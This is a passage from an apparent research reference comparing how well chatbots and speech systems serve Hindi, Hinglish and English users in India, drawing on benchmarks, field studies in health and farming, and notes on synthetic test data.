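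Leaving out the country matters even more when a question is about rules. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts on topics such as unemployment insurance, in English and Chinese, without naming a country. When told to give a single answer, the models assumed American rules in 74.5% of answers to English prompts and Chinese rules in 53.3% of answers to Chinese ones. Otherwise, they often answered English prompts in general terms or compared several countries.

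Wang and Suresh didn't test Hindi. If Hindi has the same effect as Chinese did, the loan request in Hindi or Hinglish would lead a chatbot to answer about Indian banks, while "What do I have to do to get this loan?" might bring advice about American credit scores. Adding "in India" to the English version should solve most of the problem.

Models do better in English on other questions, even some with a local setting. For *MultiNRC* (Fabbri, Mares and colleagues, 2025), native speakers of French, Spanish and Chinese wrote more than 1,000 difficult questions. One French maths problem involves buying a house under *viager*, an arrangement in which the buyer pays the elderly occupant monthly until the occupant dies. Models scored about 10 points higher when such maths problems were translated into English. Translating questions about customs and traditions made no large difference.

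The researchers kept only questions that at least three of five models failed in the original language, which gives English an advantage on the second attempt. But they chose the questions about traditions the same way, so this probably doesn't explain the whole 10 points. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that models can recall the background to the maths problems more easily in English, whereas the traditions are often too obscure for the models to know in either language.

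The riddles and puns were left untranslated because they stop working in English. One French riddle depends on *délice* ("delight") being masculine in the singular and feminine in the plural. Someone who wants help with a Hindi pun has to quote the Hindi, whatever language the rest of the message is in.

*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) tested models on factual questions about topics of local interest in 31 languages. For most languages, models scored higher on questions in the local language than on the same questions in English. Hindi was the clearest exception. Models did reasonably well on the Hindi questions but even better on the English translations. The Bengali questions were among the hardest in the set, but their English translations were among the easiest.

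One possible reason is that much about India is written in English, including many newspapers, court judgments and university textbooks, whereas facts about a small European country may appear mainly in its own language. Hupkes and Bogoychev suggest a simpler reason, that the models were worse at reading Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Both could be true, and newer models should read these languages better.

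The table shows how much the result depends on the questions and the model. A positive number means that the first language did better.

| Questions | Model | First language minus English, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday situations, 14 languages | Gemini 2.5 Pro | +8.1 |
| Local facts, 31 languages | Gemini 2.0 Flash | +6.1 |
| Local facts, 31 languages | GPT-4o | +3.1 |
| Facts about India, in Hindi | Gemma 4 31B | +4.7 |
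| Facts about India, in Hindi | Sarvam-30B | −10.1 |
| Maths in a local setting, 3 languages | Average of 14 models | About −10 |

The two rows on India come from *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (Jain, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), which took 3,471 questions from sources such as Indian textbooks and exam guides. Google's Gemma did better in Hindi than in English. Sarvam's model did much better in English, despite its dedicated training on Indian languages.

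Gemma's lead in Hindi may not be real, because a smaller Gemma model marked the answers and may have accepted wrong ones more often in Hindi. The lead was largest in law, at 62.3% to 50.8%, even though many law answers are dates, which shouldn't depend much on language. Some of the paper's other figures can't be right. It gives Gemma 70.1% for commercial studies in Assamese, but no whole number of correct answers out of 153 comes to 70.1%. The Hindi and English scores don't have this problem.

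The older study by Rohera and colleagues also gives mixed results for Hindi, despite its firm conclusion. On a scale from 1 to 5 for factual accuracy, Gemma 2 9B scored 3.69 in English and 3.45 in Hindi, but GPT-4o scored 4.24 in English and 4.32 in Hindi. GPT-4o's small lead in Hindi could be chance, since the study used only 200 questions in each language, but these scores still give a GPT-4o user no reason to switch to English. The case for English was stronger for other Indian languages, such as Bengali, in which Gemma 2 9B scored only 2.69.

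Prompting in the local language doesn't always help with questions about local culture. *Tears or Cheers?* (2026) tested two open models on the emotions that people in different cultures would feel in a given situation. Matching the prompt's language to the culture did not reliably improve the answers. The models may know too little about these emotions for the language to matter, as with the obscure traditions.

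Translation seems to do little harm to ordinary school questions. *mmPISA-bench* (2026) found that, across 43 languages, two models did no worse on machine-translated reading and maths questions than on human-translated ones. So someone who puts a maths problem into plain English is unlikely to lose much.

Even when a person writes in Hindi, the model may translate the question into English before reasoning about it. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that models sometimes make mistakes at this step that they would probably have avoided by reasoning in the original language. Users who write good English can prevent these mistakes by translating the question themselves, but users with weaker English may introduce mistakes of their own.

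### Reading and checking the answer

A correct answer in English is of limited use to someone who can't follow it. People often read a second language better than they write it, but a person may manage to write a short English question about a loan and still be unable to follow a 400-word answer on collateral, guarantors and floating rates.

Users who switch to English can still ask for the answer in Hindi, but this doesn't make the model's reasoning easier to check if the reasoning is still in English. *MET* (2026) presents a method for training models to reason about moral questions, intended to let people check the reasoning in their own language. In its tests, forcing a small model, Qwen3-4B, to reason in the user's language without further training lowered its score by 2.17 points on average. Someone who reads the reasoning might accept that loss, but most people read only the answer.

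People don't necessarily read answers more critically in their own language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) had bilingual people judge 30 answers in English and 30 in their other language. The researchers multiplied how often people relied on confidently worded answers by how often such answers were wrong. For GPT-4o, this measure of risk was nearly 1.6 times as high in Japanese as in English. People were therefore more likely to end up believing something false in Japanese, though not necessarily because they trusted the answers more, since the measure also depends on how often the model was wrong.

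### Warmer in Hindi, more exacting in English

Changing language can also change a chatbot's manner. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) analyzed 309,815 conversations in which people asked Claude for something without a single right answer, such as advice or feedback. The sample drew equally on three Claude models and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai.

For each conversation, Claude itself recorded which of 339 values its reply expressed, such as encouragement or accuracy. The researchers used the values that tended to occur together to build four scales, one of which runs from warmth to rigour. They adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, so the results shouldn't simply reflect Hindi speakers asking about different things.

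Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it was more likely to be polite, use humour and praise people's ideas. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence.

This difference in manner isn't an error like a wrong exam answer. One reviewer of a business plan may begin with its strengths and another with a flaw in its budget, but both reviews are accurate if both mention the flaw. People also expect different manners in different languages, so a reply that seems refreshingly direct in English might seem rude in Hindi. Anthropic says it isn't yet sure how much of the variation is desirable.

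The warmer reply is an error if it leaves out the hole in the budget, or mentions it so gently that the reader misses it. Anthropic gives a similar example, in which two people ask for feedback on the same plan in Hindi and Russian and get different impressions of its quality. The study recorded values and didn't check whether Hindi replies left out more problems, but Claude's readiness to correct details in English suggests that they might.

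Some of the warmth in the Hindi replies may come from the language itself. Hindi builds politeness into its pronouns and verbs, as in the respectful *aap* for "you", and Claude may have counted this as warmth when it labelled the replies. The four scales together account for only 15% of the variation in Claude's values, so a particular Hindi reply may well be blunter than a particular English one.

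Other chatbots may behave differently. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compared features such as emotional expression and tentativeness in models' advice on personal relationships in 12 languages. The effects of the prompting method varied substantially between models. Someone who wants blunt criticism in Hindi can ask for a list of the plan's weaknesses, though neither study tested how well that works.

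### Which language to use

English is the better choice for a person who writes it well and is using a small or older model, especially for maths, programming or general knowledge. With the strongest chatbots, the gain on these subjects is too small to justify much effort. English also makes sense when the result has to be in English, as with a job application. Several models did better on questions about India when asked in English, so such questions don't automatically call for Hindi. However, an English question about Indian rules should name India.

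A user's first language is better when they can't express the whole request in English or couldn't check an English answer. A loan applicant might know how to say in Hindi that their income is seasonal and that their brother owns half the land, but leave both facts out in English. Even a model that answers better in English couldn't make up for the missing facts. The first language also suits wordplay, and probably local situations that are hard to explain to an outsider.

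Hinglish suits people who think mostly in Hindi but know English terms such as *loan* and *interest rate*, because they don't have to write whole sentences in English. The tests of small models on factual questions support this, since English words in Hindi questions raised scores considerably. The evidence for strong chatbots is thinner, because none of the accuracy tests that compared English with the user's first language included Hinglish. For a difficult technical question, English is probably still the safest choice for someone who knows it well.

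Giving instructions in English while leaving the question in Hindi has no clear advantage. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* with system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Across five languages, including Hindi, three small open models did slightly worse with English instructions than with instructions in the language of the question.

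When a mistake would be costly, a bilingual person can ask in both languages. In the *MultiLoKo* tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged about 34% on questions in the local language and 28% on the English versions. Of the questions it got right in at least one of the two, it got only 46% right in both. Together these figures imply that at least one of the two answers was right for about 43% of the questions:

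(34.4 + 28.3) ÷ (1 + 0.46) ≈ 43

Users who ask in both languages still have to work out which answer to believe, and two matching answers can both be wrong. But if the chatbot answers in Hindi that a loan needs a guarantor and in English that it doesn't, they know to ask the bank about it.

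## Access in India: field studies, cost and provision

People can ask a chatbot questions in both English and Hindi only if they know both languages. In India's 2011 census, the most recent with language figures, about 129 million people (10.6% of the population) named English as their first, second or third language. More than five times as many, about 692 million (57%), named Hindi, including 528 million who named it as their mother tongue.

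Both totals are rough. People reported their own languages, and nobody tested whether those who named English could write a question about a loan in it. English has probably spread since 2011. The Hindi total also includes about 50 million speakers of Bhojpuri, which the census counts under Hindi although speech software handles it much worse than Hindi.

### Where Indians use chatbots

Anthropic analysed about a million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in November 2025. India accounted for 5.8% of them, second only to the United States, but ranked 101st of 116 countries relative to its working-age population. Four states accounted for over half of India's conversations, though they had about 22% of the country's population at the 2011 census.

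| State | Share of India's Claude use | Share of India's population, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Maharashtra | 15.5% | 9.3% |
| Tamil Nadu | 13.2% | 6.0% |
| Karnataka | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| Delhi | 10.5% | 1.4% |

Language alone can't explain this pattern. Delhi, where most people speak Hindi, has by far the highest use per person of the four, while few people in Tamil Nadu speak Hindi. But Delhi is mostly one rich city, so it isn't quite comparable to whole states. Anthropic located users by IP address, which can place a mobile phone in the wrong state.

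Anthropic points to income and the software industry instead. The four states contain India's main technology hubs, and 45.2% of Indian tasks on Claude were related to software, the highest share of any country. India's use per person is also about as high as expected for its income.

Language may still affect use. People in many other low-income countries also speak languages that chatbots handle poorly, so the worldwide relationship between income and use may already include an effect of language. Within India, people who know English also tend to have higher incomes and are more likely to work in software. To separate these effects, researchers would have to compare people with similar jobs and incomes who differ in how well they know English.

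The only regional figures in OpenAI's report on India rank states by how much paying subscribers use ChatGPT for coding. Telangana, which includes Hyderabad, comes first, followed by Karnataka and Tamil Nadu. The ranking does not measure how many people in each state use ChatGPT.

ChatGPT's Indian users seem to be a broader group than Claude's. About 35% of their messages on consumer plans concern work, compared with 51% of Indian use on Claude, so Claude's figures may overstate how closely overall chatbot use follows the software industry. A little under 60% of ChatGPT's Indian users have typically masculine names, although the gap is narrowing. Worldwide, people with typically feminine names send slightly more than half of messages. Women in India may therefore be using chatbots less for reasons that improving the chatbots' Hindi wouldn't fix.

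### Patients at an eye hospital

Usage figures don't measure how well chatbots serve people who don't write in English. In an early study from 2023, Jin and colleagues translated English health questions into Spanish, Chinese and Hindi and found that models did worse in all three than in English. However, patients didn't write the translated questions, and the models are now old.

*HEALTH-PARIKSHA* (Gumma, Raghunath and Sitaram, 2024) used questions that people awaiting cataract surgery at a large city hospital, and their relatives, sent to a WhatsApp chatbot. They could type or speak in English, Hindi, Tamil, Telugu or Kannada. Of the 749 questions, 666 were in English and 19 in Hindi. The researchers classified romanised and mixed questions by matrix language, the one that supplies the grammar. They give examples of code-mixing but do not report how many questions were mixed. One patient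 asked, "Agar operation ke baad pain ho raha hai, to kya karna hai?" ("If there is pain after the operation, what should I do?").

Hindi may be scarcer in the dataset than it was among the questions patients sent, because Gumma and colleagues kept only the questions whose draft answer a doctor had approved without changes. The chatbot transcribed spoken questions, translated them into English if necessary and drafted answers with GPT-4. If transcription or translation errors spoiled a larger share of the Hindi questions, more of those would have been excluded. The dataset therefore probably underrepresents the failures that matter most for access.

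The researchers had 24 models answer the questions from the same hospital documents. GPT-4o scored each answer's factual correctness from 0 to 2 by comparing it with the doctor-approved version.

| Model | English questions | Hindi questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.62 | 1.21 |
| GPT-4 | 1.56 | 1.26 |
| Mistral Large | 1.42 | 1.26 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| Aya 23 35B | 1.00 | 1.05 |

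There were only 19 Hindi questions, so GPT-4's drop of 0.30 equals three answers going from fully right to wrong. The Hindi questions were also different from the English ones and may have been harder. Native speakers checked some of the marking and mostly ranked the models in the same order as GPT-4o did, but they judged whether answers had the same meaning as the doctor's version, not whether they were factually correct.

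Most models understood "kanna operation" (*kanna* is Tamil for "eye"), and their answers to the Hinglish questions were close to the doctors' versions. But when someone asked in English how soon a patient could take *karwat* (turn over in bed), one model gave advice about cooking and another about children. Misspelled English caused more trouble than mixing languages. One model told a patient who wrote "saving" for "shaving" that patients "should not be saved for more than 15 days".

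### Health workers who know little English

Most of those patients wrote in English, so they may not be the people with the most to lose. Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues (2024), in *ASHABot*, studied a group much closer to that description. ASHAs (Accredited Social Health Activists) are village women who visit homes and advise on pregnancy, vaccination and childcare, usually after only a few weeks of initial training. India has about a million of them. All 18 ASHAs the researchers interviewed knew Hindi, most also knew Mewari, a language of Rajasthan, and none listed English.

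Twenty ASHAs in Rajasthan had access to a Hindi chatbot on WhatsApp for three and a half months in 2024. It searched government health manuals and used GPT-4 to write answers. Of the 1,761 messages the ASHAs sent, 1,040 were questions the chatbot had suggested, 470 were voice recordings and 251 were typed. Almost two-thirds of the questions they composed themselves were therefore spoken, and the share is probably higher because some ASHAs dictated messages that were counted as typed.

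One ASHA said Hindi is hard to type because of its "half letters", the shortened forms Devanagari uses when consonants join. This is direct evidence that the keyboard matters, at least for people who can't switch to English.

The chatbot answered about 84% of the clinical questions. It replied "I don't know" to the rest and passed them on to nurse-midwives. The nurse-midwives agreed on answers to only 19 questions, and those answers took an average of 59 hours to arrive.

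Two doctors rated the accuracy of the chatbot's answers at 94% and 85%, but the questions came from test users before the chatbot went into the field, so these figures may not apply to the ASHAs' own questions. When polled, the ASHAs marked 95.7% of answers as helpful, though people who need advice can't always tell when it is wrong. One ASHA also sent nearly a third of all the messages.

Several errors came from translation and transcription. The chatbot translated *ASHA* as "hope", the word's meaning in Hindi, and transcribed *Antara*, an injectable contraceptive, as "Anna". In testing, translating questions into English didn't reduce the number of "I don't know" replies. The chatbot gave 32 when GPT-4 received the Hindi question, 35 when it received only an English translation and 32 when it received both.

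Test users also found the chatbot's Hindi "too pure", so the researchers replaced Microsoft's translation software with GPT-4, which produced easier Hindi.

ASHAs praised the chatbot's detailed explanations. By contrast, *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) reports that civil society organisations thought health workers preferred concise answers and patients preferred longer, more reassuring ones. The organisations warned that their impressions were no substitute for asking users. In *We Are Tired of Explaining*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) did ask ASHAs, 20 of whom tried a chatbot for practising difficult conversations about family planning. The study was qualitative, so it is better evidence of the workers' needs than of chatbot errors.

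### Romanised messages about pregnancy

*Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) used 3,153 messages from a maternal health charity's WhatsApp service to test whether models can recognise emergencies. The messages are in English, Nepali and five Indian languages. They include the 860 Hindi messages described at the start of this reference, 702 of which patients wrote in Latin letters. The researchers counted how many messages used each script, but not how many mixed languages.

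Human annotators, following guidelines from medical experts, labelled each message as an emergency, not an emergency, or too vague to tell. They agreed on 87.5% of a sample of 200 messages. The table compares the models' labels with theirs, with results averaged over Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen3 model with 80 billion parameters.

| Annotators' label | Models' label | English | Native script | Romanised |
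|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Emergency | 68.1% | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Emergency | Not an emergency | 16.1% | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Emergency | Too vague | 15.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Not an emergency | Not an emergency | 77.3% | 83.4% | 67.4% |
| Not an emergency | Too vague | 20.2% | 12.8% | 25.2% |

Models recognised almost as many emergencies in romanised text as in native script, and were less likely to dismiss a romanised one as routine. They did worse on romanised text mainly by calling clear messages vague, which is dangerous only if the service doesn't then ask for details. Khullar and colleagues call the script gap a critical safety liability, but the failure to flag about a third of emergencies in any script is a larger problem.

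The charity's users wrote different messages in each script, which could explain some of the difference. To check, the researchers had GPT-4o translate 453 English health prompts into both scripts. Models still scored 5.4 points lower on the romanised versions. The score combines how many cases of each label a model finds with how often it applies that label correctly. Sarvam-M, although designed for Indian languages, lost nearly 7 points on the real messages.

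The gap looks fairly easy to reduce. Having GPT-4o rewrite romanised messages in native script raised its score from 75.9% to 80.1%. Rewriting every message as part of a longer prompt made GPT-4o miss more emergencies, but rewriting only the messages it had classified as vague raised its score and the share of emergencies it identified.

The paper also estimates that the gap could cause nearly 2 million extra errors at the charity. It multiplies the 41 million people the charity has reached since 2014 by the 56% of messages that are romanised and by an 8.6% drop in performance. This assumes that everyone the charity has reached sends a message for a model to sort, and that the drop in the score equals the share of messages misjudged, so the estimate only illustrates the possible scale of the problem.

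### A maternity chatbot in three languages

The most informative successor to these studies is *MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which tested a WhatsApp chatbot for pregnant women and new mothers in English, Hindi and Assamese. The test questions were based on the same 150 patient profiles in each language, and experts had decided how urgent each case was.

| Language | Cases needing care that the chatbot caught, out of 90 | Immediate emergencies it caught, out of 45 |
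|---|---|---|
| English | 82 | 45 |
| Hindi | 80 | 44 |
| Assamese | 77 | 42 |

The English and Hindi results differ by only two cases, which could easily be chance. The Assamese results are slightly worse, in line with other results for languages with less text. The chatbot recognised an immediate emergency but advised same-day care five times in English, six in Hindi and three in Assamese.

Jha and colleagues say real questions to the service are often code-mixed, but their main results don't separate those from the rest. They had Google's Gemini mark answers to 781 real questions, and three maternal health experts reviewed 59. Translating a question into English before searching the medical guidelines made the answers slightly less correct, another sign that going through English can make answers worse.

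Their tests also showed that the chatbot's emergency messages were at first available only in English. Experts had written these messages, which replaced the model's answer when the chatbot detected danger. A woman who asked in Hindi could therefore have received ordinary advice in Hindi but emergency instructions in English. The researchers planned to translate the messages.

A randomised pilot that began in February 2026 compared the new chatbot with the service's older question-answering system. Among about 30,000 users, those with the new chatbot sent an average of 1.14 substantive messages in two weeks, compared with 0.73 for those with the older system. But 79% of people with the new chatbot sent no substantive messages. The researchers say that greater use doesn't establish better health, and the main results don't show whether Hindi and Assamese speakers benefited as much as English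 speakers.

### Whether voice removes the barrier

A person who speaks the loan request doesn't have to choose between Devanagari and Latin letters or decide how to spell *padega*. Speech recognition software makes those choices instead, and can get them wrong. The usual measure of its errors is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. The rate can exceed 100% if the software adds enough extra words.

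*Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on unscripted telephone conversations among more than 36,000 people in 15 languages. It scored the systems against human transcripts and accepted alternative spellings.

| System | Hindi | Chhattisgarhi | Bhojpuri | Maithili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam Audio | 5.0% | 17.6% | 20.9% | 24.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.0% | 17.2% | 18.4% | 25.6% |
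| GPT-4o Transcribe | 33.9% | 45.2% | 49.0% | 60.4% |

If each word had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, all eight words of the loan request would be correct about two-thirds of the time. At Sarvam's error rate for Bhojpuri, they would all be correct about 15% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because real errors cluster and many do no harm. Still, an error rate that looks low in Hindi can be noticeable, and the rate for Bhojpuri is a serious obstacle.

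Error rates varied more with language and place than with income. They were mostly below 10% in the Hindi-speaking districts of the north and higher in northern Bihar, Kerala and inland Karnataka. They were also slightly higher for people with higher incomes, perhaps because they mixed in more English. Everyone in the study had joined through an online platform, so it probably missed the people least used to technology.

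Mixing English into spoken Hindi causes extra speech recognition errors, but how many depends on the software. *Vaani Benchmark V1.0* (2026) measured how often systems replaced words with wrong ones. Google's Chirp 3 did this for 10.2% of Hindi words and 12.8% of English words. A Hindi system called Shrutam did it for 12.8% of Hindi words and 28.3% of English words.

Companies in India are rapidly introducing software that listens to medical consultations and writes the doctor's notes. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) found no large public test based on real Indian consultations. The four organisations interviewed for the paper had each built their own tests, so hospitals can't compare the results.

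### From mushrooms to mosquitoes

Farmers' spoken questions are harder to transcribe than ordinary conversation. Chandrashekar, Singh and Pedapudi (2026), in *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts*, tested speech recognition on 10,934 recordings from Farmer.Chat, an advice service run by the nonprofit Digital Green. Farmers and their agricultural advisers made the recordings in the field, often with other people talking nearby. The table gives word error rates against human transcripts. For Gemini and Microsoft, the researchers kept only one speaker's words from each recording.

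| System | Hindi | Telugu | Odia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Speech-to-Text | 16.2% | 33.2% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.5% | 37.9% | 37.8% |
| Microsoft Azure | 25.6% | 41.8% | 35.1% |
| Sarvam | 28.7% | 46.5% | 35.8% |

Sarvam's error rate here is far above its 5% for Hindi in the telephone conversations. The difference comes partly from noise, regional speech and farming vocabulary. Its system had probably also improved between the two tests, and this study doesn't seem to have allowed for alternative spellings the way the telephone test did.

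Word error rates also count harmless and harmful mistakes equally. One of the most common errors in Hindi was writing *makai* for *makka*, both of which mean maize. Another error changed *gehun* (wheat) to *gaon* (village), which changes the meaning of the question. When Chandrashekar and colleagues gave farming terms more weight, Gemini did better than Google in Hindi, although Google made fewer errors overall.

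Errors can also grow as a question passes from one program to the next. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. Most transcribe a spoken question, translate it into English, find an answer and reverse the process. One service transcribed the English word *mushroom*, pronounced the Hindi way, as *machchharon*. The translation program correctly turned this into "mosquitoes", so the farmer got an irrelevant answer.

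The same services could support Hindi fairly easily but had difficulty with Bhojpuri. Many farmers in Bihar speak Bhojpuri, which the census counts as Hindi, so a service that works well in standard Hindi can still exclude them.

Voice still reached people whom text would have missed. Collis and colleagues say ordinary telephone lines were indispensable for women and older farmers with little experience of smartphones. In a survey of more than 800 farmers across both countries, satisfaction was high, but a third said the information wasn't easy to understand. Those with less education were more likely to say so. About 30% of respondents had some higher education, so the survey may understate the problem for farmers in general. It did not measure harvests or incomes.

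### Who pays, and who waits

Hindi uses more tokens than English, so it costs service operators more, though the choice of model affects the price far more. People who use a free service face other problems. The charity Khushi Baby provided phones to the ASHAs in Rajasthan and paid for their mobile data, but some regularly had to delete their chats because the phones were full, losing advice they might have wanted to read again.

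Voice also takes more data than text and usually more time. The farm advice services typically ran at least four models for each spoken question, and all struggled to answer consistently within five seconds. One service cut its average wait 25-fold, to just under ten seconds, mainly by using computers in India and sending smaller audio files. Someone typing to a chatbot in English avoids most of this delay because the question needs no separate transcription or translation.

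### What companies and the government have done

Anthropic (2026) says that in 2025 it began collecting better training text in ten Indian languages: Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Telugu, Tamil, Punjabi, Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam and Urdu. It reports that this improved its models but gives no figures. Claude's Hindi exam scores have risen since then, but newer models are better in many ways, so it is unclear how much the new text contributed. Odia, Assamese, Maithili and Bhojpuri are not on the list, although speech software handles most of them worse than Hindi.

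Anthropic also supports a WhatsApp helpline that gives people updates in Indian languages on their court cases, and is working with Indian organisations on tests of farming and legal questions. Its announcement describes the purpose of these projects but does not cover whether people with little English have benefited from them.

OpenAI has concentrated on speech. In Business Standard's *India is shaping how OpenAI builds products, says CTO Vijaye Raji* (2026), the company describes new Hindi voices and says its latest voice model is better at understanding speech that mixes languages, but gives no error rates. It plans to add voice in other major Indian languages, starting with the most widely used, at a pace that depends on how much training data it can get. OpenAI also launched its cheaper Go subscription in India first.

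The company describes Indian use as "audio-first", but in its own data from earlier in the year, Voice Mode was the only measured tool on which India was not above the global median. Both could be accurate, because people who dictate messages through their keyboard, as some ASHAs did, aren't using Voice Mode, and habits may have changed during the year.

Indian developers have produced some of the clearest measured improvements. Sarvam's speech system had the lowest error rate in most of the languages Bhogale and colleagues tested, and the company's tokenisers make Indian languages cheaper to process. But better speech recognition doesn't show that more people are getting useful advice.

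The government's Bhashini programme provides translation and speech tools for Indian languages that other organisations can build into their services. Collis and colleagues rate its translation models among the best available, but both Bhashini and Google sometimes mistook *dhaan* (paddy, also spelled *dhan*) for a word meaning money. Collis and colleagues don't report how often this happened or whether Bhashini brought in farmers who would otherwise have gone without advice.

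BharatGen, a government-backed project to build Indian AI models, has developed a farming chatbot that accepts spoken questions in Hindi and English. *Intent Aware Context Retrieval for Multi-Turn Agricultural Question Answering* (2025) reports that the chatbot responds in under six seconds on average. The response time does not show whether farmers act on its advice.

### Whether the gap will close by itself

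The case for optimism rests mainly on Hindi. The strongest models answer exam questions almost equally well in Hindi and English, the best speech systems recognise about 19 in 20 Hindi words correctly over the telephone, and the maternity chatbot caught nearly as many urgent cases in Hindi as in English. ASHAs who did not list English among their languages used a chatbot in Hindi. If cheaper models keep improving, many services could get most of these gains by switching to a newer model.

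But companies have most reason to improve their models first in languages with many speakers and plenty of data, and OpenAI says it will start with those. Someone who speaks only Bhojpuri may then wait longest, despite being less able to use English instead than a programmer in Bengaluru. Better models also don't give someone a working phone or translate an emergency message that exists only in English.

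The evidence supports both accounts, for different groups. Hindi speakers with a phone are served much better than they were a few years ago, while speakers of smaller or less standardised languages remain well behind, especially in speech. It is much less clear whether people who know the least English are catching up in how much they benefit from chatbots. Jha and colleagues mention a separate, ethically approved trial of the maternity chatbot. It could begin to answer this question if it reports health outcomes by language and by how much English each woman knows.

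## How tests differ from what people type

Most of the accuracy figures in earlier sections come from questions that researchers wrote, translated or altered. These figures may not apply to someone asking a chatbot about a loan if the test questions differ much from real messages.

### From labelling words to answering questions

Before chatbots became common, tests of code-mixed text mostly required software to label it. Two collections from 2020, GLUECoS and LinCE, included tasks such as identifying each word's language and part of speech, although GLUECoS also had some question answering. In the loan request, the correct language labels are English for *loan* and Hindi for the other seven words. A program could produce those labels without being able to explain what a loan applicant has to do.

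*Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (Sheth, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) reviews 327 studies and describes a move from such narrow tasks to broader tests. Newer tests, such as the one by Das and colleagues, give a model an instruction and mark its answer, which is closer to what chatbot users want. But the text is often less realistic, because many newer tests use Hinglish that a program made from English or Hindi, while the older tasks relied heavily on real social media posts.

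Tests differ from what people type partly because real Hinglish questions with known answers are hard to find. Singh looked for some before resorting to a dictionary, and couldn't access the Hindi–English part of LinCE online. Natural Hinglish is easier to find. *COMI-LINGUA* has 376,000 hand-annotated items in both scripts, but its labels cover language and grammar, so they can't be used to check whether a chatbot gives good advice.

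### Whose language the datasets contain

*Representativeness as a Forgotten Lesson for Multilingual and Code-switched Data Collection* (Doğruöz, Sitaram and Yong, 2023) examined 68 mixed-language datasets published since 2008.

| | Speech | Social media |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 29 | 39 |
| English is one of the languages | 72% | 92% |
| Informal language | 72% | 97% |
| Speakers' or writers' ages described | 36% | One dataset |

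Hinglish is better covered than most language mixtures, making up 28% of the social media datasets, but nobody knows where the writers lived. This matters because, according to research that Doğruöz and colleagues cite, Hindi speakers in cities and villages mix in different amounts of English, and older and younger speakers mix in different ways. Formal writing is also scarce in these datasets, although people have used Hinglish on an Indian government website.

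To show how ignoring where speakers come from can affect accuracy, the researchers trained speech recognition software on mixed Mandarin and English from either Hong Kong or Singapore. One version's error rate on Hong Kong speech was 26% after training on Hong Kong recordings and 55% after training on Singaporean ones. Singaporeans use words from Hokkien, another Chinese language, that Hong Kong speakers don't. The two collections may also differ in topic and recording quality, so place may not explain the whole difference.

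Even a perfect sample of social media posts might not resemble messages to a chatbot. *Beyond Bilingual* notes that nearly all research on mixed writing uses public or semi-public platforms, where people choose a language partly to present themselves to an audience. Someone asking ChatGPT about a loan has no such audience. *Minimal Pair-Based Evaluation of Code-Switching* (2025), which presents a test built largely from Twitter posts, acknowledges that the writers' ages, locations and language skills are unknown.

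### How researchers make synthetic Hinglish

Early programs followed grammatical theories, according to the survey *A Two-Way Street* (Mazumder and Anil, 2026). One theory, the equivalence constraint, allows a switch only where both languages put the words in the same order. A strict reading rules out the Hinglish loan request, because "for" comes after the noun in Hindi (*loan ke liye*) and before it in English. Switching between *loan* and *ke* therefore breaks the rule, unless *loan* counts as a word Hindi has borrowed. The matrix language theory allows the request because Hindi supplies the grammar and English supplies only a noun.

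Later programs learned from examples where to switch languages. Since 2023, the cheapest method has been to ask a language model for mixed text, though the quality depends on the languages. ChatGPT wrote fluent Singlish, the English-based mixture spoken in Singapore, but did badly at mixing English and Tamil.

Winata and colleagues had GPT-5.2 mix Hindi and English in four ways for their factual questions, and native speakers rated samples on a scale of 1 to 5.

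| Instruction to GPT-5.2 | Natural, in Devanagari version | Natural, romanised | Accurate, in Devanagari version | Accurate, romanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace words at random | 4.74 | 4.10 | 4.92 | 4.17 |
| Mix naturally | 4.76 | 4.31 | 4.88 | 4.46 |
| Mix naturally, keep English grammar | 4.38 | 3.89 | 4.89 | 4.06 |
| Mix naturally, keep Hindi grammar | 4.93 | 4.54 | 4.88 | 4.67 |

Every accuracy score fell when GPT-5.2 romanised the text, although changing the script should not change the meaning. The model probably made mistakes or chose spellings that the raters found hard to read. The raters preferred the Devanagari versions but also said that informal Hinglish is usually written in Latin letters. So a sentence can score highly for naturalness even though people rarely type it that way.

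These ratings are also high compared with others. Sheth and colleagues cite human evaluations that found only 60–65% of synthetic mixed text acceptable. Mazumder and Anil conclude that no existing score is reliable enough to discard the bad sentences automatically. *CodeMixBench* (2025) gives the example of a sentence that switches between Chinese and English at nearly every word. It gets the maximum score on two standard measures of mixing but is hard to read.

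### How synthetic Hinglish differs from the real thing

The Indian programming student who described a counting function in Hinglish wrote *krne*, *bar* and *ata* where others would write *karne*, *baar* and *aata*. Machine-romanised text usually has only one spelling for each word, which can make a test too easy, as it did for the language identifier IndicLID.

Some synthetic Hinglish mixes scripts, though people usually type it in Roman letters. *Small Wins Big* (2026), a study of sarcasm, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to put Hindi words in Devanagari into English sentences. The loan request would come out as something like "What do I have to do to get this कर्ज़?" People checked the quality of these translations, but even a good translation may be something hardly anyone would type.

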